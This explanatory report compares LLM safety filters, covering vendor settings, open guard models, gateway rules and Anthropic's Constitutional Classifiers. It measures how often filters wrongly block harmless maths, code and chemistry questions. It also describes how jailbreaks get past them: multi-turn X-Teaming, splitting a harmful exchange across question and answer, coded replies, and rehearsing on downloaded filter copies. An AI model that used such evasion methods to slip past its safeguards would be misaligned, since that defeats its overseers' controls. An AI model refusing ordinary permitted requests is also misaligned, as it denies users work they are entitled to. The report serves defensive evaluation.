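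The difference between Google's default and Lakera's probably reflects what each company sells. Google trains the model behind its filter and can rely on the model to refuse some requests. Lakera may be protecting a model with very little safety training, so a strict default is safer, even if most customers will want to relax it.

Deployers may also copy the settings in sample code without thinking of them as defaults. In an earlier version of its guide to Model Armor templates, Google Cloud's sample code set the detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections to "low and above", the strictest level. The sample in the current version, *Create and manage templates*, uses "high", the most lenient. Google generally advises starting this detector at medium for most applications, so neither sample matches its advice.

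### Which setting wins

Large organisations often have several settings for the same model. In Microsoft's service, a deployer can attach a filter configuration to a model and override it by naming a different one in an individual request. An agent (an assistant that can use tools) can also have its own configuration, which entirely replaces the model's, even where the model's is stricter.

In Microsoft's example, a model has violence detection on its inputs and outputs, but the agent using it has no violence control configured for tools. The filter checks the user's question and the final answer but does not check what the agent sends to its tools or what the tools return. A security team that had carefully configured the model could easily miss this gap.

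Central rules can reduce the risk. Microsoft lets an administrator set guardrail requirements for model deployments across a subscription. Google's Model Armor has "floor settings", which define the minimum that every template in an organisation's projects must meet. Both give the deployer's security staff some control over the teams that build the products, but end users have no say in these rules.

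### What the deployer and the user learn from a block

When Microsoft's filter acts, it can report the category, the severity level and whether it filtered the text to the deployer's software. Prompt Shields reports only whether it detected an attack and whether the request was filtered. Amazon provides more detail. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists fields for the category, the filter's confidence, the strength the deployer chose and the action taken. A deployer who sees low confidence and high strength knows that medium strength would have let the text through.

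When Google blocks an answer, it returns the scores and the stop reason "SAFETY" but leaves the answer field empty. The deployer can see that the filter rated the answer as dangerous, but can't read it to check whether the filter was right. When Google blocks a prompt, the reason it gives may be only "other" or "unspecified".

Lakera's main result is a single true-or-false field. A deployer can also request a breakdown that lists each detector, whether it found anything and its confidence level. In non-blocking mode the main field is always false, so a deployer who recorded only that field during a trial would conclude that the filter had found nothing.

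Model Armor's non-blocking mode has a similar problem, because it sends results to Google's logging service and they are lost if the deployer hasn't enabled that service. By default, Model Armor doesn't store the text it examines. This protects users' privacy, but nobody can investigate a disputed block unless the deployer had already turned on logging.

Lakera and Model Armor return a verdict, and other software has to act on it. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to models and filters, returns an error by default when Lakera flags a request. It can also be set to record the flag and let the request continue.

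The deployer decides what the user sees when the filter blocks content. Google's examples for Model Armor include "I cannot generate content of that nature" for hate speech and a generic error for a suspected jailbreak. Neither message would help the history teacher or the hospital administrator work out what to change. Google does advise deployers to give users a way to report content that was blocked by mistake.

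### Tests of competing products

The companies' documentation covers how to set these filters but not how well they work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters on three large cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells competing security products and advertises them in the report, so it had a commercial reason to find weaknesses.

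Unit 42 put the same language model behind all three filters and turned every setting to its strictest level. It sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including factual questions, maths problems, code reviews and requests for images. It also sent 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark, chosen because they had already succeeded against a model.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at the input | Harmless prompts blocked at the input |
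|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (52.8%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91.1%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (92.7%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance. But it also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, which is too large a difference to be chance. Of its 131 false positives, 95 were maths questions. Platform 2 is a competitor's product and still did well, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole comparison as marketing.

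If these rates held in traffic where 100 requests in a million are harmful, about 5% of the requests Platform 1 blocked would be harmful, compared with 1.5% for Platform 2 and less than 0.1% for Platform 3. Ordinary users probably send fewer maths problems than Unit 42 did, so Platform 3 might do better in practice.

The filters might wrongly block people who work with code more often than other users. All six harmless prompts that Platform 2's input filter blocked were code reviews, and so was the only one that Platform 1's blocked. Platform 2's average false positive rate of 0.6% therefore understates how often it would block a programmer, or an administrator who pastes in a script.

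Unit 42 also switched off the input filters to test the output filters. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left 14 for the output filters. Platform 2's output filter stopped 13 of them, Platform 1's stopped nine and Platform 3's stopped eight. Platform 3 therefore had the strictest input filter but the least effective output filter, though 14 cases are too few for a reliable ranking.

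Two weaknesses in the report affect Platform 1 in particular. Of 123 jailbreaks, Unit 42 counts 65 as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven unexplained. If all seven were blocked, the catch rate would be 58.5% instead of 52.8%. Unit 42 also describes "low" as the usual name for the strictest setting, which is correct for Microsoft and Google but wrong for Amazon. Unit 42 may well have set every platform correctly, but it kept the platforms anonymous, so nobody outside can check. Customers also can't use the results to choose between the products.

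By contrast, *GuardSet-X* (2025), an academic benchmark, found that guardrail models often lean towards missing harmful content rather than blocking harmless content, which resembles Platform 1 more than Platform 3. However, Unit 42 had chosen the strictest settings, which would push its results towards false positives.

*GuardSet-X* also found that most of the models remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks and that performance varied widely between risk categories. A single catch rate for a product could therefore hide a category in which it performs badly. Larger models were not always better, so a deployer who pays for one won't necessarily get a better filter.

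### Who answers when the filter is wrong

Microsoft makes its customers responsible for ensuring that applications built on its OpenAI service comply with its Code of Conduct. This appears to apply even when Microsoft's filter misses a harmful answer. A deployer that kept every default setting could cite this in its defence, but the guide doesn't say it would be enough.

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models produce. To stay covered, customers have to keep some filters on in certain scenarios. If an application displays code that matches a public source, they may also have to comply with that source's licence. Microsoft's filter guides describe no similar protection for customers when a filter misses a jailbreak or blocks a lawful request.

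The deployer also pays directly for some of the filter's mistakes. When the filter on a serverless deployment blocks a request or an answer, Microsoft charges for both the safety check and the use of the model. Anthropic waives the charge for early refusals in its cyber category.

Microsoft's guardrails for agents, including the checks on tool calls and on what the tools return, are still in preview. Microsoft offers no service-level agreement for preview features and recommends against using them in production. These checks matter most for an assistant that can read email and act on it, because a prompt injection could do the most damage there.

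Deployers also have to look for weaknesses themselves when their users speak a language the vendor has not tested. Microsoft trained and tested its harm filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. For other languages, such as Polish or Arabic, it says that the filters can work in many cases but that accuracy may vary, and it asks customers to test them.

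### What the deployer cannot find out

None of the guides gives a measured error rate for any level. Google describes the risk of false positives at Model Armor's three levels as "very low", "moderate" and "high". Lakera promises "very few false positives, if any" at L1. Deployers cannot use these descriptions to estimate how many legitimate users a filter will block.

A deployer can estimate a filter's false-positive rate by running harmless requests through it. Lakera provides a simulator that compares how much of a customer's past traffic each strictness level would flag, but someone still has to read the flagged requests to decide which were harmless. The simulator also can't identify attacks that every level missed.

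Estimating the catch rate requires a collection of known attacks, and even one as large as Unit 42's leaves a lot of uncertainty. Platform 2 caught 112 of 123 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 95% for its true catch rate, and only on similar attacks. A small software firm is unlikely to have 123 good jailbreaks, let alone enough to test each category separately.

Test results can also go out of date when a provider updates its filter. Google says it doesn't update Gemini's adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, so a test should remain useful until the deployer changes models. Model Armor lets deployers choose a filter version. Amazon updates its filters automatically, so test results may go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing.

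Deployers can report the mistakes they find. Lakera provides a support address, Google directs customers to its support service, and Microsoft has a feedback button in its testing area. Microsoft asks for the specific prompt and error but no private or sensitive information, so in the hospital case the firm would have to remove names and other personal details from the administrator's email before sending it. The filter might treat the edited version differently, and Microsoft's staff may have no original to compare it with, because Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts for content filtering.

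## Guardrail software and models that anyone can download

Microsoft, Amazon and Google run their filters on their own servers, so customers can test them only by sending requests. Other developers let anyone download their filters. A deployer can run one on its own computers, measure its errors and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But the deployer also has to assemble the prompt-security layer, usually by combining a toolkit, which controls when each check runs, with a filter model, which classifies the text.

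### A layer built with NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA. The deployer describes the layer in a text file called `config.yml`. The short example in NVIDIA's *Configuring YAML File* names OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model that will answer users and gives it one sentence of general instructions, which NVIDIA compares to a system prompt. A deployer could put a safety preamble there. The example then lists one check on the input and one on the output.

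If either check flagged the hospital administrator's question or the answer, she would normally get a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, in *SoK*, a survey and comparison of guardrails).

Both checks in NVIDIA's example are "self checks", in which a general-purpose language model judges whether the text is acceptable. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) criticises the toolkit's reliance on such models because they can be biased towards their own output. It also warns that the toolkit had no control on cost, so a simple request could be unexpectedly expensive. In a tutorial, NVIDIA recommends using Meta's filter model Llama Guard inside the toolkit and says it moderates content significantly better than the self check.

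Some checks use numeric thresholds. An example in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sets two for jailbreak detection, 89.79 and 1845.65. Both depend on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. Few deployers could guess the effect of changing 1845.65 to 1,500, so they would have to test it. Wang and colleagues tested another perplexity filter, with its own threshold, and it let through every attack in eight of the nine types they tried.

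The toolkit can also check documents that the software retrieves for the model, the course of a conversation, and the actions an assistant takes. NVIDIA calls these checks retrieval, dialog and execution rails. The short example checks only the user's message and the model's answer, so the hospital's software firm would need to add these rails to the file.

If a deployer streams an answer before the filter has finished checking it, users could read part of an answer that the filter then rejects. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* leave streaming off but set an option called `stream_first` to true. As its name suggests, this option sends text to the user before the check has finished. Redpanda's gateway instead holds each batch of text until it has passed.

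NVIDIA has added a faster engine that runs checks in parallel, but it supports only certain built-in checks on content, topic and jailbreaks. If the file contains anything else, the toolkit falls back to the older engine and issues a warning, though the deployer can make it stop with an error instead. Since the older engine can still run the checks, a deployer who misses the warning probably loses speed rather than protection.

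The original paper on the toolkit, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), advises deployers to test their rails thoroughly before using them in production. One reason to do so is that the sample file on the project's page, NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, lists a check called "activefence moderation on input" among the checks on output.

### Gateways that work with any model

A company with many AI applications can put a gateway between them and the models they use. The gateway handles only text, so it works with any model. Kong, which makes gateway software, offers plug-ins that block requests or add instructions to them.

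Kong's *Enforce responsible AI behavior using the AI Prompt Decorator plugin* shows how to place safety instructions in front of every chat request, telling the model to refuse biased prompts, protect personal data and avoid unsafe output. The plugin works like Mistral's `safe_prompt`, except that the company running the gateway writes the instructions. The team that built an application might not know that the gateway is adding them.

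The AI Prompt Guard plug-in compares the user's messages with lists of allowed and denied patterns. In an example for an IT help assistant in Kong's *Allow and deny*, the plug-in allows requests that contain "what is", "how do I", "install", "configure", "reset" or "troubleshoot", and denies requests that contain terms such as "hack", "phish", "malware" or "cve".

These lists would block reasonable questions from the administrator. "What would this script do if a colleague ran it?" contains none of the six allowed phrases, so the gateway would block her message unless the text she pasted happened to contain one. The gateway would also block "What is this malware?" and "How do I install the fix for this CVE?" because each contains a denied term as well as an allowed phrase. CVE numbers are the standard public labels for known software flaws, and a careful administrator should ask how to install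 the fixes.

The advantage of a list is that anyone who has it can work out in advance what it will block. Kong can also identify the pattern that caused a block, but only if the deployer turns on verbose error messages. It gives no such detail when it blocks a request for matching no allowed pattern.

Another Kong plug-in compares meanings instead of exact wording. Kong's *Allow and deny messages* allows "Questions about cats", denies "Anything related to dogs", and sets a search threshold of 0.7. A second model calculates the similarity, so the filter can catch paraphrases, but its decisions are harder to predict.

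Gateways also need a rule for requests they can't check. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard*, a similar plug-in for another gateway, can let the request through, let it through and log a warning, or reject it. Mistral's `block_on_error` setting offers the same choice between failing open and failing closed.

### Four ways to set strictness

Toolkits and gateways can pass text to a specialised filter model. The main open ones differ in what a deployer can adjust.

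| Filter | What it returns | How the deployer changes its strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Safe or unsafe, with a harm category | Edit the list of categories |
| LlamaFirewall | Results from several scanners | Choose which scanners check which messages |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a harm category | Count "controversial" as safe or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A label under the deployer's policy, with the reasoning | Rewrite the policy |

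Meta built the first Llama Guard on its Llama 2 language model. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Llama Guard's output as a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". Deployers can replace Meta's harm categories with their own, but *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that the result depends on how well the model understands them. Later versions include Llama Guard 3 and the larger Llama Guard 4.

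Meta's LlamaFirewall is a framework for protecting AI agents. It combines a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections with a check on the agent's reasoning and another on the code it writes.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model reads the deployer's policy each time it classifies something, so the deployer can change the rules without retraining the model. The software firm in the hospital example could write a policy that allows explaining a suspicious script but not improving one. The deployer can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort and read the model's reasoning, which should help the deployer tell whether a mistake came from the policy or the model.

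This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI's larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Maginative also reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. TechInformed adds that the computing time can make it impractical to check everything. A deployer might therefore use the model only for requests that a faster filter has flagged.

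### One request through Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba developed Qwen3Guard. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. The deployer's software treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Suppose the filter labels the administrator's question controversial and assigns it to "Non-violent Illegal Acts", the category that includes hacking. That verdict would be plausible, because the question contains nothing explicitly prohibited but someone else could misuse an explanation of how the script works.

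| Step | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the question | Controversial | Controversial |
| What the software does | Blocks the question | Sends it to the model |
| Label on the answer | None, because there is no answer | Safe, if the model only explains the danger |
| What the administrator sees | A refusal | An explanation of the script |

The filter returns the same result in both cases, and the deployer's code determines what happens next. The deployer could also choose a policy in between, such as treating controversial requests as unsafe only when they concern self-harm.

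According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, Qwen3Guard returns its verdict as lines of text, and the deployer's software has to extract the label. Each verdict starts with "Safety:", so software that searched only for the letters "safe" would find them in every verdict, including the unsafe ones.

The label on an answer also doesn't show whether the question was harmful. In an example from *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), Qwen3Guard receives a question about making a bomb and a polite refusal, and correctly labels the response safe. A deployer who recorded only the labels on answers would never notice the attempt.

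Zhao and colleagues trained strict and lenient versions of the filter on one half of their data and ran them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They labelled a text "controversial" when the versions disagreed, rather than asking people to judge it. The label therefore marks texts near the filter's boundary, which may not be the ones people would argue about.

Their account of this process also contradicts itself. They say that extra safe examples make a filter more permissive, but then describe the strict version as the one trained with extra safe examples. Anyone retraining the filter would need to find out which statement is right.

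A separate version of Qwen3Guard checks answers as a model generates them. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look harmful or controversial, to avoid acting on a single odd token. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first token it flagged was in the sentence that human annotators marked as the start of the problem.

### How far the developers' own scores hold

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on seven English sets of prompts. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (another name for the catch rate):

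F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen3Guard model scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode does much better on Aegis and much worse on the other two sets in the table, so neither setting is more accurate in general. The results differ because the people who labelled the three sets had different ideas about what counts as harmful.

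The averages in the last row are calculated from the Qwen report's scores and do not appear in the report itself. Its headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each set. A deployer has to choose a mode before knowing what users will send, so the lower averages in the table are more realistic. They are also slightly below the 87.0 that Zhao and colleagues measured for PolyGuard, a rival with only one setting.

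The same results suggest that filters do best on tests from their own developers. NVIDIA's NemoGuard had the highest score of any filter on Aegis 2.0, a set of prompts created by NVIDIA researchers. On HarmBench, which came from a different group, it scored 75.2, while Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and PolyGuard all scored above 98. WildGuard tied for first on its developers' test set, with 88.9, but scored 72.1 on OpenAI's.

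Qwen3Guard's biggest lead on Chinese prompts was also on a test that Qwen made itself, about politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in strict mode, and the best competing filter scored 48.3. The competitors may have had little training on Qwen's definition of the category, so the gap could reflect a difference in rules as much as in ability.

Results in English can also be a poor guide to results in other languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching the largest Qwen3Guard model from strict to loose mode lowered its English score from 92.1 to 74.8 and its average across 30 less widely tested languages from 83.9 to 43.9. A deployer who found loose mode acceptable in English could get a much weaker filter in other languages.

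Newer versions of a guardrail model don't always score higher. In Qwen's tests on English prompts, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. Qwen was testing a competitor's products, but it had no obvious reason to favour the older one.

### Independent tests with jailbreaks

A filter's scores on ordinary harmful prompts don't show how well it works when someone is trying to get past it. Wang and colleagues tested nine types of jailbreak on an open model, Llama 3 8B, protected by a range of guardrails. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer scored 5.

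| Guardrail | Attacks it let through | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard, checking the input | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard, checking the answer | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Prompt Guard, checking the input | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard, checking the input | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner, checking the input | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Llama Guard's input check stopped about 30% of the attacks but reduced the success rate by only one percentage point. Most of the attacks it caught would have failed anyway, because the model refused them or gave an answer that was less than fully harmful.

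Results also differed greatly between types of attack, which the averages don't show. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages and adapts as it goes, succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner checking the input. With X-Teaming excluded, GuardReasoner cut the average success rate from 15.2% to 3.7%. Most of these filters made little difference against a determined attacker who could hold a conversation with the model.

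Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, had particularly uneven results. It stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet, but none of 315 harmful prompts written in Bengali. Llama 3 still seldom gave a fully harmful answer to the Bengali prompts, but a deployer using a less safe model could not count on that.

Stricter filters wrongly flagged some harmless requests. One version of a filter called SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of prompts chosen because they look harmful but aren't. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the question and fewer than 5% when it also read the answer, but checking the answer took longer.

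Wang and colleagues tested the original Llama Guard and an early Prompt Guard, but not Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, so their figures are better evidence about the limits of this kind of filter than about which one to download now.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades a system's safety on ordinary harmful prompts, then again with publicly known jailbreaks applied. It calls the difference between the two grades the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested scored worse with the jailbreaks.

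MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tests complete systems, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to a filter. It also doesn't name the systems, so a deployer can't use the results to choose between them. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) points out that widely used safety benchmarks, including the MLCommons series, test single messages. In Cisco's own tests, success rates for single-message and multi-message attacks differed by up to 55 percentage points on the same model. Cisco sells AI security products, but the X-Teaming results are consistent with this finding.

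### Filters that react to trigger words

A filter can also make mistakes because it has learned to associate a word with attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) found this in two open filters for prompt injection, ProtectAI's and Meta's Prompt Guard. Both flagged a harmless sentence that contained the word "ignore", which is common in injected instructions. *InjecGuard* also examined the internal workings of ProtectAI's filter and found that it gave the word far too much weight.

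"InjecGuard: Benchmarking and Mitigating Over-defense in Prompt Injection Guardrail Models" introduces NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain words common in prompt injection attacks. Filters can wrongly flag these prompts because of those words. The paper also presents InjecGuard, a filter trained to avoid this mistake, which was later renamed PIGuard.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer filters on NotInject, using three groups of 113 prompts that contain one, two and three trigger words respectively. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged no prompts with one trigger word, one with two and four with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged three prompts, all with three trigger words. IBM's Granite filter did worst, flagging two prompts with one trigger word and 12 with three.

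These results look much better, but the newer filters mostly detect harmful content in general. InjecGuard studied filters that specialise in injections, and the problem may persist in those. Qwen3Guard's mistakes would also be hard to remove by adjusting a threshold, because its average confidence in them was around 80%.

*Safety Reconstructed* proposes its own filter, LLaDA-Guard, which made no mistakes on the 339 NotInject prompts. Google's ShieldGemma also made none, but the two versions in Qwen's comparison had the lowest average scores on English prompts. A filter can do well on NotInject by flagging very little, so a deployer should also check its catch rate.

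### Who gains from an open filter

InjecGuard is good evidence that defenders benefit from access to a filter, because its researchers could look inside ProtectAI's model to find the cause of a mistake. A customer of a closed service who noticed the same pattern could only report it and wait for a fix. Open filters also let people publish comparisons that others can repeat, unlike Unit 42's.

Deployers can repair open filters such as Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard because their licences allow modification, but a small software firm may not have the data or staff to retrain one. A published fix reaches only the deployers who install it, whereas Amazon can update its filter for every customer at once.

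The argument against openness is that attackers can download the filter too. They can test any number of prompts on a private copy, where no provider can see the failures or close their account. They can then use only the successful prompts on the real product. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3Guard may do worse against sophisticated, targeted attacks.

They didn't measure how much worse. Wang and colleagues didn't either, because although some of their attacks targeted the model behind the filter and others adapted along the way, none used the filter's internals. These tests therefore don't show how much a private copy helps an attacker. X-Teaming's results suggest that an attacker may not need one, and the closed filters in Unit 42's test also missed some public jailbreaks.

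An attacker who downloads the filter may still not have the deployer's whole system. Someone practising on gpt-oss-safeguard would have to guess the policy, and someone practising on Qwen3Guard would have to guess how the deployer treats controversial requests. But if the deployer keeps every published default, attackers can practise on an exact replica.

Researchers could settle the question by comparing the cost of beating the same filter with and without a copy of it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks safeguards by what it would cost to jailbreak them reliably. It covers four leading AI models rather than open filters, but the same measure would work for both.

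The benefits of open filters are better documented than their harms. That makes them a reasonable choice for blocking insults or sexual content, where one missed request does limited damage. The evidence is less reassuring for requests about weapons, where a single success could do great harm. Anthropic keeps the classifiers it trains from a written "constitution" on its own servers.

An openly available guardrail model does little for a user who has been wrongly blocked. The hospital administrator could download Qwen3Guard and run her question through it, but she would learn nothing from the result unless the software firm told her that the assistant uses Qwen3Guard, which version it runs, and whether it uses the strict or loose setting.

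## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. The early versions covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which targeted universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer.

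Anthropic chose this target because making such a weapon takes many steps. Someone without scientific training would need detailed, reliable answers to most of their questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works for only one question would leave them stuck at the next.

### From written rules to a filter

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited content categories in plain English. Sharma and colleagues print one about chemical weapons. The prohibited categories include acquiring, producing and weaponising the most strictly controlled chemicals. The permitted list is much longer and includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products.

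The permitted list also contains crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and ransomware, because this classifier should react only to chemical weapons. It should therefore flag neither the hospital administrator's question about a suspicious script nor a request to write ransomware. The model's own training or another filter would have to stop the ransomware request.

Anthropic then has a language model write questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic uses a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and another model removes any refusals that still appear. Software creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless text collected by contractors.

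The permitted list helps the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false positives. Adding training examples generated from the list improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry gives such content lower scores, so Anthropic can set a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless requests.

Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. The input classifier learns to block requests about prohibited subjects. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, whatever the code is for, because the output classifier might not be able to interpret a coded answer.

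After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the service stops the answer.

Training this classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, and a harmful answer can open with a harmless paragraph. Sharma and colleagues train it on a score that changes as training proceeds:

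score at token t = (1 − ω) × p(t) + ω × (highest p so far)

Here p(t) is the classifier's estimate at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learns from its estimate at every token, which keeps training stable. Later, it learns only from the highest estimate, which matches real use, where a single estimate above the threshold stops the answer.

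The service sometimes stops an answer too late. In a check on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it interrupted 117 answers (about 1.2% of all attempts) only after they had revealed harmful information.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They tried to make the model answer ten prohibited CBRN questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all of them. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

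Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result therefore shows that a filter can resist skilled attackers if it refuses nearly half of all requests, which is too many for any commercial service.

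A programming error led to one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A deployer or provider that tested only the classifier would have missed the error.

The grading was imperfect too. Some of the highest-scoring answers did well largely because they were long, and Sharma and colleagues believe many were much less useful than their scores implied. If they are right, the grading made the prototype look weaker than it was.

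To estimate what the result means for a real weapons project, the paper assumes that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the most successful participant, it assumes that the classifiers let through a full answer for 60% of steps and a partial one for the rest:

chance of completing a step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

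The chance of completing every step of a 50-step project falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). For a ten-step project, it falls only from 60% to 7%. The paper highlights the 50-step case but acknowledges that real steps depend on each other and that an attacker can recover from a mistake by asking again. Both figures for the protected model are therefore probably too low.

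### A version fit for ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues then trained more lenient classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering only chemical weapons. They first set limits on false positives and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks, the order *Beyond AUROC* recommends.

Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them on its own and to 4.4% with the classifiers. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% is not a typical failure rate.

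In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out an increase of zero, but if the estimate is right, the classifiers would refuse 3,800 more conversations in every million.

People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers more. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which tests science at PhD level. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so some of them result from Anthropic's choice of a smaller one.

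The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A company that serves millions of conversations may find this harder to accept than the extra refusals.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours trying.

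No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses.

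These are fair points, but a determined group could spend far more than a week and would have no reason to report its success. The demonstration produced a universal jailbreak even though it took fewer hours than the estimated total for red-teaming the prototype. Lower refusal rates may have made the system somewhat less robust, though the questions and participants also differed.

Recorded attacks are a weak substitute for live ones. Sharma and colleagues found that the improved classifiers stopped more of the red-teamers' old prompts than the prototype did, but cautioned that nobody had yet targeted the new version.

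### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that fixes a weakness in the two-classifier design. The input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer, so a harmful exchange could get through if each half looked harmless on its own.

Attacks that exploited this gap usually made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker would therefore get worse advice, but the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could lower the model's performance less.

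The first change replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the question and then keeps checking the answer in light of it. This more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. The filter also needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

To reduce compute use, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight classifier in front of the stronger one. The lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user.

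They then replaced the cheap classifier with a "linear probe", which uses numbers that Claude has already computed while processing the text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are Claude's internal numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and a higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. Claude computes the a's anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system averages z over recent tokens so one odd word doesn't cause an alarm.

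Like the earlier output classifier, the probe is trained on labels for whole exchanges. Training therefore weights each token's error in proportion to exp(z), with z averaged in the same way. The harmless opening of a harmful answer has a low z, so scoring it as harmless adds little to the loss. When the probe confidently scores part of a harmless conversation as harmful, z is high, so training corrects the error strongly.

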